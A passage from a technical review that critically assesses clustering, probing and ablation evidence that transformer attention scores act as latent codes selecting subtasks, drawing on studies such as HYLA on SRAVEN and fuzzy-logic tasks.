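The fuzzy-logic plots have a more serious problem, unrelated to t-SNE. Schug and colleagues varied the last token but kept the inputs of the worked examples fixed, so all the points for a given function come from the same set of examples. If the second-layer codes depend on the examples at all, each function may get its own cluster, even in a network that has not inferred the function.

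If each function forms its own cluster, colouring the clusters by first term will look tidy even if the codes don't reflect terms. Each function has only one first term, so its cluster gets a single colour. It would be clearer evidence if functions with a common term lay close together, but the plots are poorly suited to showing this because t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve the distances between clusters.

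To make the comparison in the original eight dimensions, one can average the codes for each function, find the function with the nearest average, and count how often the two functions share a term. Each of the 120 functions shares a term with 28 of the other 119, so chance would give about 24%.

Even a much higher rate might only reflect similarity between the worked examples. Two functions that share a term return the same output whenever that term is the largest, which happens on average for at least a third of inputs, so their examples look alike. Drawing new examples for every sequence would remove most of this problem. If codes for the same term still clustered together across different examples, the network would have to be extracting something about the term.

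The SRAVEN plots are better evidence because each rule belongs to 120 of the 330 combinations and appears with many different numbers. If the codes for one rule cluster together across these puzzles, the cluster is hard to explain by any one context.

### Addition and subtraction

Schug and colleagues also averaged the SRAVEN codes for each rule and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In HYLA, the averages for addition and subtraction were very similar. They suggest that the network might use one code for both rules and flip the sign of the operands.

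This is arithmetically plausible. Modulo 8, subtracting 3 is the same as adding 5, so a network that had already replaced 3 by 5 could use its addition operation for both rules. The rules would then differ only in the layer's input, as in the two-head example above, where an earlier layer flipped the sign of a feature and the code stayed at (1, 1).

The code might instead mark that both rules combine two numbers that vary freely from row to row. Or an earlier layer may compute the result in both cases, and the final layer may only pass it on. Supporting the sign-flip account would require finding the flipped operand in the hidden state that enters the final layer.

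An average code can also misrepresent the individual codes. If half of a rule's codes are (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which matches none of them. In HYLA, the length of the average code can be used to check for this, because HYLA rescales each code so that the mean of its squared entries is 1. With 16 heads, every code therefore has length √16 = 4. If the average code's length is close to 4, the individual codes nearly agree, but if it is much shorter, they point in different directions.

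Cosine similarities are harder to interpret for softmax attention because all its scores are positive. The cosine between two codes can therefore never be negative, and a large component common to all the rules pushes every value towards 1. For example, the averages (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.98 even though a different head dominates in each. Subtracting the overall average from each rule's average before comparing them would make such differences visible.

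The same method could test whether a network handles constant and the four progressions with one formula, a possibility raised earlier. If it does, their five average codes would be nearly alike. Schug and colleagues comment only on addition and subtraction.

### A test without pictures

Schug and colleagues do not quantify how well the clusters agree with the rules. Measuring this agreement is not difficult, and it should be done in the original eight or 16 dimensions.

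K-means is the simplest algorithm for clustering the codes. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts with k centres. It assigns each code to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its codes, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. HDBSCAN instead groups codes that lie in dense regions and labels those in sparse regions as noise. The user sets a minimum cluster size but doesn't have to choose k.

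One can choose k without labels by running k-means for a range of values and keeping the one with the highest average silhouette score. Projecting the codes first would make this score unreliable. Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE plot can have a perfect silhouette score of 1 when the score of the original data is arbitrarily close to 0. In *CODEX*, Mathes, Inman and colleagues (2023) grouped short descriptions of video-game episodes and reported silhouette scores of 0.90 to 0.92, but they ran HDBSCAN after reducing the data to two dimensions with UMAP, a related projection method, so it is hard to know how much of the separation existed before the projection.

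Ordinary distance between codes is not ideal either, because it treats all heads as interchangeable. If two heads have the same head matrix, the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) select the same operation, yet they are as far apart as codes for two unrelated operations. In standard attention, one can measure the distance between the operations directly. Let d(h) be the difference between two codes in head h. Let G(g,h) be the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the head matrices of heads g and h. The squared distance between the two operations is then

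Σ_g Σ_h d(g) G(g,h) d(h)

If two heads have the same matrix, all four entries of G are equal, so the distance between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is zero. The table G only needs to be computed once per layer. HYLA would need a different measure because its value network is nonlinear.

Once the clusters are fixed, the labels come in. The adjusted Rand index looks at every pair of codes and asks whether the two belong together according to the clusters and according to the labels. Let S be the number of pairs that are together in both, C the number together in the clusters, L the number together in the labels, and N the number of all pairs. By chance, one would expect E = C × L / N pairs to be together in both. The index is

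ARI = (S − E) / ((C + L)/2 − E)

The adjusted Rand index equals 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random groupings. Adjusted mutual information measures how much knowing a code's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label. It subtracts the reduction expected by chance, then divides by the largest possible reduction minus that same chance amount, so its maximum is also 1 and its average for random groupings is also 0.

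In *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, Wu and Varshney (2024) used both indices to study a related question. They trained a six-layer transformer on 50 invented tasks, each a small table that pairs input symbols with output symbols. An instruction made of other symbols specified which table to use. They applied k-means to the 768-dimensional hidden states of the input token and compared the clusters with the task labels, which the network never received. Agreement rose during training and levelled off at high values, and they found similar agreement in several pretrained language models. Hidden states are not latent codes, so these scores don't apply to latent codes, but parts of the design can be reused to test them.

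As a baseline, Wu and Varshney also clustered the word embeddings that enter the first layer, and agreement there hardly changed during training. An untrained network with the same architecture would be a good baseline for the latent codes, because it might already produce one cluster per function in the fuzzy-logic setup, where the examples are fixed.

They also changed single words in some instructions and paired the altered instructions with a new task. The network mostly put these near-copies into separate clusters, so it did not group instructions only by their appearance. SRAVEN allows a similar test. The row 2, 4, 6 fits both addition and progression +2, and only the other rows reveal which rule applies. One could compare codes from puzzles where the relevant feature's last row is 2, 4, 6 under addition with codes from puzzles where it is 2, 4, 6 under progression. The last row and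 the answer would be the same in both cases, so a consistent difference between the codes would point to the rule.

Two choices in their procedure push the scores up and would be better avoided. They applied t-SNE before k-means whenever it improved the result, and for the pretrained models they reported only the layer with the best score. The clusters also agreed strongly with other labels, such as the source of the instruction. A high score for one set of labels therefore doesn't rule out another, and tests should compare the codes with several sets of labels, including the size of the answer.

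Shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the index shows how high it can get by chance. In fuzzy logic, the shuffle has to move term labels between whole functions, because all codes for a function come from the same examples and are not independent. Shuffling labels one code at a time would make almost any clustering look significant.

### What a middling score can mean

Take three rules with four codes each, and suppose that k-means puts two of the rules into one cluster and the third into another. There are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. The labels put 3 × 6 = 18 pairs together. The clusters put together 28 pairs from the group of eight and 6 from the group of four, which makes 34. All 18 pairs with the same label are also in the same cluster, so S = 18. The chance value is E = 34 × 18 / 66 = 9.27, and

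ARI = (18 − 9.27) / (26 − 9.27) = 0.52

Adjusted mutual information for the same grouping is about 0.69, with the average of the two entropies as the maximum. Neither score looks high, but all the codes for any given rule fall in the same cluster, and the only error is that two rules share one.

Some other groupings give similar scores, and others give very different ones. The calculation for the rows with eight rules assumes that there are many codes and that the rules are equally common.

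| Grouping | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Three rules, four codes each: two rules share a cluster | 0.52 |
| Three rules, four codes each: two rules exchange one code | 0.54 |
| Eight rules: addition and subtraction share a cluster | 0.87 |
| Eight rules: constant and the four progressions share a cluster | 0.31 |

The first two rows have nearly the same score, although one shows an orderly merger and the other shows a mistake in each of two clusters. The last row shows the low score a network would get if it solved five rules with the single formula described earlier. A table of how many codes from each rule fall into each cluster makes these cases easy to tell apart, so it should accompany any index.

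Two rules can share a cluster because the network reuses a common operation or because it confuses them, and its answers help to show which. If it solves addition and subtraction equally well while their codes coincide, it must distinguish them somewhere other than in this code, as reuse would require. If it adds when it should subtract, the shared cluster reflects an error. Researchers who expect certain rules to merge should also write down the coarser grouping before they run the clustering, and score the codes against both the original rules and that grouping. If they are free to combine eight rules afterwards, they can make almost any set of clusters look sensible.

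## Evidence from probes trained to predict the subtask

A probe measures how well codes and subtasks agree, which people have to judge by eye in cluster plots. It is a simple classifier trained on codes with known subtask labels, then scored on how often it predicts the right label for other codes. This tests the second of the four claims, that codes match named subtasks. If the test codes come from held-out combinations, it can also test the third. Schug and colleagues trained probes on codes from both of their tasks.

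### Logistic regression on a latent code

Their probes use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the code's numbers into a probability. For a yes-or-no label, such as whether a fuzzy-logic function contains a particular term, the formula for a code (a₁, …, a_H) is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁a₁ + … + w_H a_H + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to make the correct labels in the training set as probable as possible. With more than two labels, each label r has its own weights and offset, which give it its own weighted sum s(r). The probabilities are then

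P(r) = exp(s(r)) / Σ_j exp(s(j))

and the probe predicts the label with the highest one.

In the two-head layer described at the start, the code (1, 1) selects addition and (1, −1) selects subtraction. A probe for addition with weights (0, 4) and offset 0 gives addition a probability of 98% for the first code and 2% for the second. The code (0.1, 0.1) also selects addition, at a tenth of the strength, but the probe gives addition a probability of only 60% for this code.

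A linear probe suits latent codes because a standard attention layer also uses the code linearly, summing the head matrices weighted by their scores. The probe has few parameters, which limits how much it can memorize. A yes-or-no probe on eight heads has nine, and a probe that chooses among SRAVEN's eight rules from 16 heads has 136.

A low score from a linear probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. If the codes for one rule lie near (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the codes for another lie near (1, 1) and (0, 0), no straight line separates the two rules, but a more flexible classifier could easily separate them.

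### The fuzzy-logic probe

For fuzzy logic, Schug and colleagues trained classifiers for each layer to predict a function's terms from the code of the last token paired with itself. They report that the terms can be decoded on unseen functions, but they plot the scores without giving the values.

Their measure is the F1 score. Each term occurs in 15 of the 120 functions, or 12.5%, so a probe that always predicts "absent" is right 87.5% of the time without using the code at all. F1 ignores correct "absent" predictions:

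F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A probe that always predicts "absent" has no hits, so its F1 is 0. Suppose that 150 of 1,200 codes come from functions with the term, and that another probe flags 160 codes, 120 of them correctly. It has 40 false alarms and 30 misses, so its F1 is 240 / 310, or 0.77. Its accuracy would be 94%, only about seven points above the 87.5% that the first probe would get on the same codes.

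However, F1 scores show that the codes help only if they are clearly above 0.22, because a probe that always predicts "present" finds every case and scores 0.22. This baseline assumes one yes-or-no classifier per term. The plots of the codes distinguish a function's first and second terms, so the classifiers may instead choose among the 16 terms for each of these two positions, which would change the baseline.

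It is also unclear which functions the probe was trained on. Schug and colleagues collected the codes from functions held out of the network's training, and they say they evaluated the probe "on held-out tasks". That could mean they trained it on codes from the network's training functions and tested it on codes from the held-out ones. A high score would then support reuse, because a boundary fitted to the training functions would also work for new ones.

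The probe may instead have been trained and tested only on codes from held-out functions. If the training and test functions differed, a high score would show that terms can be decoded from the codes for new functions, but not that the network uses the same codes for new functions as for familiar ones. The evidence would be weakest if the same functions supplied both training and test codes, because each function has one fixed set of worked examples and the probe could succeed by identifying the function.

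Even in that weakest case, a near-perfect score would still be informative. With 70% of the functions held out, there are 84 new functions, and each term occurs in about 10 of them. If each function had a single code, the probe would have 84 points to separate in eight dimensions. By Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem, linear boundaries can divide these points in at most about 88 billion ways. There are about 2.8 trillion ways to choose 10 of the 84 functions, so a linear probe could perfectly separate at most about 3% of these choices. All 16 terms are therefore unlikely to be separable by luck. A moderate F1 score is less informative, because the probe could reach it by memorizing some of the functions.

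### The SRAVEN probe

The design is clearer for SRAVEN. Schug and colleagues trained the probe on codes from puzzles with familiar rule combinations and tested it on puzzles with held-out combinations. They found that the codes strongly predicted the rule, especially in later layers, though they again report the values only in a plot. With eight equally common rules, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

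A random split of the puzzles would have been a weaker test, because the same combinations of rules would occur in the probe's training and test sets. A code may reflect the whole puzzle and not just the rule for the last number, so the probe could learn to recognize the combination. If a combination had four different rules, the probe could rule out the other four, and guessing among those in the combination would be right 25% of the time. The probe can't do this on held-out combinations, because they don't occur in its training set.

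The split doesn't fully solve the problem, because a code might indicate which rules occur anywhere in the puzzle, and that information would carry over to new combinations. The probe's errors would help to detect this. In a puzzle with four different rules, three of the seven possible wrong labels belong to the puzzle's other features. Evenly spread errors would fall on those three labels 43% of the time. A much higher share would suggest that the code describes the whole puzzle.

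Schug and colleagues describe the code as predictive of the "implemented rule", but the labels, like the colours in the cluster plots, show the rule that the puzzle requires, which may not be the one the network applied. Suppose the last row starts with 3, 1 and requires subtraction, but the network answers 4 instead of 2, probably because it added. If the probe predicts addition from that code, the code matches what the network did. If it predicts subtraction, the code matches what the puzzle required, and the network must have gone wrong in some other way. Scoring the probe separately on such mistakes would help distinguish these two cases.

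### What else a high score can reflect

A probe may succeed because the codes contain something correlated with the subtask. In SRAVEN, the answer alone does not help predict the subtask, but the numbers in the last row are very informative. In rows governed by constant or a progression, the second number minus the first is always 0, 1, 2, −1 or −2, depending on the rule. Guessing the rule from this difference alone would get these five rules right every time. Guessing addition for any other difference would correctly identify three in eight addition rows. Overall accuracy would be (5 + 3/8) / 8, or about 67%. Knowing the answer as well would make most addition and subtraction rows recognizable.

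| Information about the relevant feature in the last row | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| The answer | 12.5% |
| The first two numbers | about 67% |
| The first two numbers and the answer | about 92% |

A probe could therefore reach 67% on codes that reflect only the difference between two numbers. Such codes would not be trivial, because the network still has to line up the shuffled columns to find those numbers, but they would not show that it had inferred the rule from the earlier rows. In later layers, the network may already have computed the answer, which could also affect the probe's result. The comparison of puzzles that end in the row 2, 4, 6, described earlier for clusters, would be a good control for a probe too.

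This problem affects fuzzy logic less, because the inputs in the last token are independent of the function. But the inputs and the answer together provide some information about the function. For the inputs (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4), an answer of 0.6 is possible only if the function contains the term x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND x₃ AND NOT x₄, since every other term has a lower value. For any given input, the answer identifies one term in this way for 29 of the 120 functions (24%) and leaves two or more candidates for the rest.

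The fuzzy-logic task also has a built-in check. In the first layer of linear attention and HYLA, the codes contain no information about the function, so a probe tested on unseen functions should do no better than the baseline there. If it does better, something is wrong with the test.

In softmax networks, the worked examples can affect even the first-layer code before any training, and functions that share a term have similar examples. Running the same probe on codes from an untrained network would show how much of the score comes from the architecture and the data. Only the improvement over the untrained network's score supports the claim that training produced the codes.

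A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to measure this. The probe's real task is to predict a property of words, such as the part of speech. For the control task, the experimenter gives each word a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, and a high value means that memorization doesn't explain the result.

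For SRAVEN, one could give each of the 64 possible pairs of values for the first two numbers in the last row a random label from one to eight. If a probe predicted these labels nearly as well as it predicted the rules, its success on the rules would be weak evidence that the codes represent them. For fuzzy logic, one could give random labels to whole functions. This control is only useful if the probe's training and test codes come from the same functions. If the test functions are new, no probe can predict their random labels better than chance, so selectivity would equal the probe's subtask score minus chance.

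In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested a different measure, the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the codes. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in batches. After each batch, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to compress the next batch. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the total is low if the probe quickly learns to give the correct labels high probability.

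Suppose there are 1,000 SRAVEN codes. Without a probe, each label takes 3 bits to encode, because there are eight rules. If a probe does no better than chance until it has trained on 100 codes, but gives the correct rule a probability of 0.9 from then on, the total is 100 × 3 + 900 × 0.15, or about 440 bits. If it needs 500 codes, the total is about 1,580 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, so accuracy alone wouldn't show that the rules are much easier to extract in the first case.

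Schug and colleagues report none of these controls alongside their probe scores. Memorization by the probe is unlikely to explain the scores, because they tested it on held-out SRAVEN combinations and it has so few parameters. However, the numbers in the last row could still explain them.

### A baseline that uses only the input

Redhardt and colleagues show how an input baseline can work. Their probes read the hidden activations of multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention layers and so no latent codes in the sense used here. But the tasks resemble the operations of an attention layer. Each task is a function defined by one weight for each of 16 fixed matrices, with at most three weights above zero. A small network uses the weighted sum of the matrices to compute the correct output.

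The trained network receives an input and a description of the task. Redhardt and colleagues used three kinds of description: the list of weights itself, the list scrambled by a nonlinear function, and worked examples. They then trained one linear decoder to predict the weights from the network's third layer and another to predict them directly from the description. They tested both decoders on tasks that were not used to train the network. The scores in the table are R² values, as in the fuzzy-logic task.

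| Task description | Decoder on the description | Decoder on the third layer | Network on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Scrambled by an invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Scrambled by shuffling intervals | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Worked examples | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The last row is the most convincing. A linear decoder did worse than predicting the average when given only the worked examples, but it recovered most of the weights from the third layer, so the network must have turned the examples into an explicit description of the task. The first row is less convincing because the third layer's high score could just mean that the network passed its input along.

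In networks that failed to generalize, the deeper layers lost information about the weights, even though the weights were given explicitly in the input. More generally, decodability was higher in networks that performed better on new tasks. It accounted for at least 94% of the variation in performance across networks trained on different shares of the tasks, and for 84% to 93% across model sizes, depending on the type of description.

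A similar but looser relationship held for four image generators. Redhardt and colleagues wrote 27 families of prompts that combine several concepts, such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. A vision-language model judged whether the images matched the prompts. Prompt families whose components were easier to decode from the generator's activations had higher success rates, and decodability explained between 49% and 76% of the variation in success rates. Some of this relationship may reflect difficulty, since a rare or complicated concept can be hard both to draw and to decode.

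### Why successful networks contain the subtask in some form

Redhardt and colleagues also prove that one can recover the task from any network that solves nearly all tasks. Given a task description, one runs the network on many inputs and checks which task its outputs fit. If the network is right with probability above 1 − δ, and any two tasks agree on less than a share 1 − 2√δ of inputs, this procedure finds the right task with probability at least 1 − √δ. For a network that is right 99% of the time, δ is 0.01, so the procedure works at least 90% of the time if no two tasks agree on 80% or more of their inputs.

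The proof shows that some decoder must exist for any network that succeeds, so it is less surprising that the subtask can be decoded. But that decoder runs the entire network, and nothing guarantees that a linear probe on one layer will do as well. In the experiments, linear probes did work on these networks.

The theorem implies even less about latent codes. The task has to affect the network's computation somewhere, but it could do so through the hidden states or the feed-forward layers while the attention scores stay the same. A probe on the scores therefore tests whether they depend on the task, which the network's success alone doesn't guarantee.

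### Transformers that succeed without a decodable rule

Two studies from 2026 found transformers that solve their tasks even though linear probes detect little or nothing about which task applies. Both studies probed internal activations, not attention scores.

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string. Four worked examples in the input showed which one to copy. Some networks trained on an equal mix of the two tasks throughout. Others started with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an equal mix. All 100 networks with the uneven start learned both tasks, but only 22 of the 100 with the equal mix did. The comparisons between the two groups include only networks with at least 90% accuracy on both tasks.

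They then trained a logistic regression to predict which of the two tasks a sequence came from, using the hidden state of the token where the network gives its answer. They used 500 new sequences per task and probed after the embedding and after each of the two attention layers and two feed-forward layers. The probe predicted the task well only in the later layers of networks with the uneven start. Networks with the even mixture could copy the right symbol, but their hidden states did not clearly separate the tasks.

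The two groups also performed the tasks differently. Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average. In networks trained on the even mixture, accuracy fell to 52% for copying the first symbol and 43% for copying the last, so both tasks depended on that layer. In the other group, accuracy fell to 2% for the first symbol but stayed at 99% for the last. The order of the training data had changed how the networks divided the tasks among their layers, though all of them solved both.

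Their result seems to conflict with the strong correlation that Redhardt and colleagues found, but the architectures differ. In a multilayer perceptron, everything that affects the output has to pass through every layer, so a probe on any layer has access to it. In a transformer, information about the task can be stored at other tokens, so a probe on only the answering token may miss it.

Attention scores might have revealed the task here. If the second attention layer copies the first symbol in one task and the last symbol in the other, the answering token must attend to different symbols in the two tasks, so its scores for them must differ. A probe on those latent codes could then succeed where the probe on the hidden state failed, but only if it used the right pairs of tokens. Schug and colleagues probed only the last token paired with itself, which would be a poor choice for a copying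 task.

*Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies number sequences in which each number is computed from the previous two, modulo 127. In the probing experiment, each sequence follows one of two rules, and the network has to infer which one from the numbers. Linear probes for the rule performed near chance in one-layer networks and in the first layer of two-layer networks. In the second layer, they identified the rule with high accuracy, especially from the hidden units of the feed-forward layer.

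One-layer networks still learned to predict the sequences, but they needed much longer training. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested five trained networks, with one or two layers, on sequences that began with random numbers and ended with a short stretch that followed one of the rules. All five predicted the next number correctly at least 98% of the time for either rule. The researchers did not establish how the one-layer networks do this.

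One possibility is that a network doesn't need to identify the rule. The two rules in their main experiments are

q(t) = q(t−1) + q(t−2)

q(t) = 2q(t−1) + 3q(t−2)

Sequences of either kind also satisfy

q(t) = 3q(t−1) + 2q(t−2) − 5q(t−3) − 3q(t−4)

For example, 1, 1, 2, 3 follows the first rule, and the long formula correctly gives 9 + 4 − 5 − 3 = 5 as the next number. The sequence 1, 1, 5, 13 follows the second rule, and the formula correctly gives 39 + 10 − 5 − 3 = 41. A network that used this formula could handle both rules without distinguishing between them, much as one formula would cover five of SRAVEN's rules. The network would need another method to predict the fourth number, because only three numbers come before it, so the formula can't be the whole explanation. But the example shows why a probe can fail to find a rule in a network that makes correct predictions.

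Both studies also limit what one can infer from a single successful probe. The tasks stayed the same, but decodability depended on training order in one study and on depth in the other. It is reassuring that Schug and colleagues found decodable rules in several types of attention, but the same task could produce less decodable codes under other training conditions.

### Comparing two possible contents

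A probe for the subtask is more informative if a second probe tests a rival description of what the activations contain. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) makes this comparison in two-layer transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities.

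A network can predict the next state in two ways. It can identify which training chain produced the sequence and use its memorized transition table for that chain. Or it can count how often each state has followed the current one so far, which also works for chains that never occurred in training. With few training chains, the networks learned to identify the chain.

Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to test whether the output of the second attention layer in these networks contains the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of states, from which one can work out the chain, or the probability of each chain given the sequence. They concluded that the output represents the chain probabilities and does not directly encode the pair frequencies. They also found that the information it carries about the chain approached the maximum possible during training. Swapping this output between sequences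 made the network predict according to the other sequence's chain, so the network uses the information.

In the simplified description of the circuit, the network turns each neighbouring pair into a vector and the second attention layer averages these vectors, so the result is always a linear function of the pair frequencies. But there are 100 possible pairs, and the vectors in these networks have only 64 numbers, so the average can't preserve all the frequencies. The decoder results suggest that training keeps the combinations of frequencies that distinguish the chains and drops much of the rest.

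The same design would suit SRAVEN, with two probes trained on the codes, one to predict the rule and the other to predict the first two numbers of the last row. If the first probe did well and the second did poorly, the correlation between the rule and the numbers could not explain the first probe's accuracy.

The probes in the Markov-chain study were applied to the output of an attention layer, and their success doesn't imply that probes on the layer's scores would also succeed. When these networks identify a chain, the second attention layer averages the pairs by spreading its attention widely over the sequence, so the scores are similar for all tokens, whichever chain produced the sequence. The information about the chain is in the vectors that the layer averages, and a probe on the latent codes would probably find little of it.

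## Evidence from changing the network or the code

Clustering and probing only measure the codes, so they can't show what a code does. Researchers can investigate that by changing the architecture and training a new network, as Schug and colleagues did, or by editing the codes inside a trained network and seeing how its answers change. Only editing the codes tests the fourth claim, that a different code makes the network perform a different subtask.

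### How HYLA differs from linear attention

Their reasoning was that if attention really works as a hypernetwork, strengthening that mechanism should improve generalization. HYLA, the variant they built for this purpose, computes

output(q) = Σ_k ( Σ_h a(h,q,k) W_out(h) ) φ( Σ_h a(h,q,k) W_value(h) x(k) )

where φ is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. HYLA has no more parameters than linear attention, but it differs in three ways.

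HYLA rescales all codes to the same length in a step called RMSHead. For example, (0.1, 0.1) and (1, 1) both become (1, 1), so low scores alone can't stop a token from affecting the layer's output.

HYLA also uses the code twice, to mix the value matrices and then again to mix the output matrices. In linear attention, each value matrix meets only the output matrix of its own head. In HYLA, every value matrix meets every output matrix. Without φ, multiplying out the two sums gives the operation

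Σ_g Σ_h a(g,q,k) a(h,q,k) W_out(g) W_value(h)

so a layer with 16 heads mixes 256 matrix products instead of 16.

The ReLU between the two steps makes the value network a small nonlinear network with one hidden layer. Without the ReLU, the layer would still multiply each key token by a single matrix.

These changes alter what a code means. In the two-head example from the beginning, suppose both heads have the same output matrix, which writes to the first position, and differ only in the feature they read. For the key token (3, 2), the code (1, 1) now gives (1 + 1) × φ(3 + 2) = 10. The code (1, −1), which selected subtraction in linear attention, gives (1 − 1) × φ(3 − 2) = 0, so the token adds nothing to the layer's output. To subtract, a HYLA layer would have to learn different matrices.

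### Which of the changes helped

Schug and colleagues added and removed these components one at a time and trained a new network for each version. The table shows how well the networks did on held-out combinations. The SRAVEN networks had four layers and trained on 20 million puzzles. The fuzzy-logic networks received sequences of 32 tokens, with 70% of the functions held out. The ± values are standard errors over three training runs.

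| Attention type | SRAVEN accuracy (%) | Fuzzy-logic R² |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 56.6 ± 1.1 | 0.633 ± 0.023 |
| Linear | 56.3 ± 1.1 | 0.599 ± 0.052 |
| Linear with RMSHead | 59.0 ± 2.5 | 0.689 ± 0.051 |
| Linear with RMSHead and ReLU | 55.4 ± 0.3 | 0.569 ± 0.043 |
| HYLA | 69.1 ± 1.9 | 0.811 ± 0.078 |
| HYLA without RMSHead | 62.5 ± 5.7 | 0.813 ± 0.079 |
| HYLA without ReLU | 56.5 ± 0.2 | 0.845 ± 0.053 |
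| HYLA without ReLU or RMSHead | 56.3 ± 1.4 | 0.794 ± 0.074 |
| HYLA with softmax instead of RMSHead | 38.2 ± 3.0 | 0.710 ± 0.071 |
| HYLA with a deeper value network | 66.6 ± 0.1 | 0.877 ± 0.045 |

On SRAVEN, HYLA solved about 13 percentage points more of the new puzzles than linear or softmax attention, and removing the ReLU eliminated the gain. But the ReLU doesn't help by itself, since linear attention with RMSHead and a ReLU, which uses the code only once, did no better than plain linear attention. The contribution of RMSHead is hard to judge because results varied so much across the runs without it.

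The ReLU shows no benefit on fuzzy logic. HYLA scored slightly higher without it, though the difference is well within the error. Even the version with neither ReLU nor RMSHead reached 0.794, against 0.599 for linear attention. That version differs from linear attention in using the code twice, which probably explains the improvement. With three runs per network, the errors are too large for any single comparison to be conclusive, but the four versions that use the code twice without softmax all scored around 0.8.

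This result contradicts the paper's main text, which claims in its discussion of fuzzy logic that the improvement requires both RMSHead and the nonlinearity. Because a linear value network did just as well, the result also weakens the paper's explanation that a more expressive value network can represent the nonlinear terms more efficiently.

HYLA may also gain from extra computation, whether or not it reuses operations. It applies the ReLU separately for every pair of tokens, so it does more nonlinear processing than a linear layer with the same number of parameters. Schug and colleagues also tried adding capacity outside attention by replacing each feed-forward layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks with a router that sends each token to a few of them. Linear attention then rose to 64.3% ± 4.3 on SRAVEN, within about one standard error of HYLA. Softmax attention barely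 improved, and neither type improved on fuzzy logic. Extra capacity might therefore explain some of HYLA's advantage on SRAVEN, but it explains the fuzzy-logic result poorly. On fuzzy logic, the attention types also differed much less on training functions than on held-out ones, which suggests that HYLA helped with generalization in particular.

HYLA with softmax may score low because it loses most of its signal when a layer needs to gather information from many panels. HYLA uses each attention score twice, so halving the length of a code cuts its effect to a quarter. If every head spreads its weight evenly over ten tokens, each token contributes a hundredth of what it would with full attention, and all ten together contribute about a tenth.

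### One head instead of sixteen

Schug and colleagues also weakened the mechanism by training SRAVEN networks with fewer heads. They tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 heads and report noticeably lower accuracy on new combinations with one head, though they give the values only in a plot. They attribute the lower accuracy to a single-head layer no longer being able to compose operations.

Removing heads changes other things too. A single softmax head has only one set of weights over the tokens. To solve an addition row, the last token needs two numbers from different panels and must keep them separate from the numbers in earlier rows, which is difficult if one head averages everything it reads. Vaswani and colleagues originally used several heads to avoid this averaging, a reason unrelated to composing operations.

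HYLA is affected even more. With one head, RMSHead divides each score by its own absolute value, so the result is always 1 or −1. The layer therefore can't give one token more weight than another and loses most of its ability to attend selectively. The paper also doesn't report whether the remaining head became wider to compensate for the missing ones. If it kept its width, a one-head layer had a sixteenth as many attention weights as a 16-head layer.

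A cleaner experiment would keep all 16 heads with their own queries and keys but give them the same head matrix. The layer could still compute 16 different attention patterns, but it could only scale one operation. If accuracy dropped as far as it does with one head, the lack of composition would be the likely cause.

Schug and colleagues mention earlier studies that removed all but one head in some layers of trained networks with little loss in performance. Those findings don't necessarily conflict with their own result, because the networks had all their heads during training and kept several in other layers.

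The results with HYLA and with fewer heads therefore concern generalization, not what a given code does. Each version is a new network with its own codes and head matrices, and one version could generalize better than another even if its codes matched nothing a person would call a subtask.

### Making a network infer the task

In *Does Learning the Right Latent Variables Necessarily Improve In-Context Learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) made another change to the architecture to test whether representing the right task variables explicitly helps a network. They studied tasks in which a few hidden variables, such as the coefficients in linear regression, determine how all the examples in a prompt are related. An ideal predictor would infer these variables from the examples and then apply them to the new input. A standard transformer might instead compare the new input with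 the examples directly and find a shortcut that works well enough in training.

Mittal and colleagues added a bottleneck to the transformer to block such shortcuts and encourage it to infer the task variables first. They compared this model with standard transformers on a variety of tasks. It did learn to extract the variables, but it performed only about as well as the standard transformers, and its predictions were generally no better on data unlike the training data. The problem was in the later processing, which did not reliably turn the variables into correct predictions.

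Suppose the examples come from the line y = 3x + 2 and all the training inputs were between −1 and 1. A network might represent the 3 and the 2 correctly but still predict the wrong value for x = 10. A probe would find the right coefficients in this network, so anyone who assumed that the network uses whatever information a probe can decode would wrongly expect the prediction to be right.

Similarly, a latent code may correctly indicate the rule for a new puzzle even though the rest of the network fails to apply it. The four-layer networks fail on enough new SRAVEN puzzles that there could be many such cases.

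Redhardt and colleagues found that decodability correlates with generalization. If forcing a network to extract the task variables doesn't improve its predictions, easier decoding may accompany good generalization without causing it. HYLA's gains are compatible with this, because HYLA changes how a layer uses its code without forcing the network to infer the task explicitly.

### Swapping the codes of two puzzles

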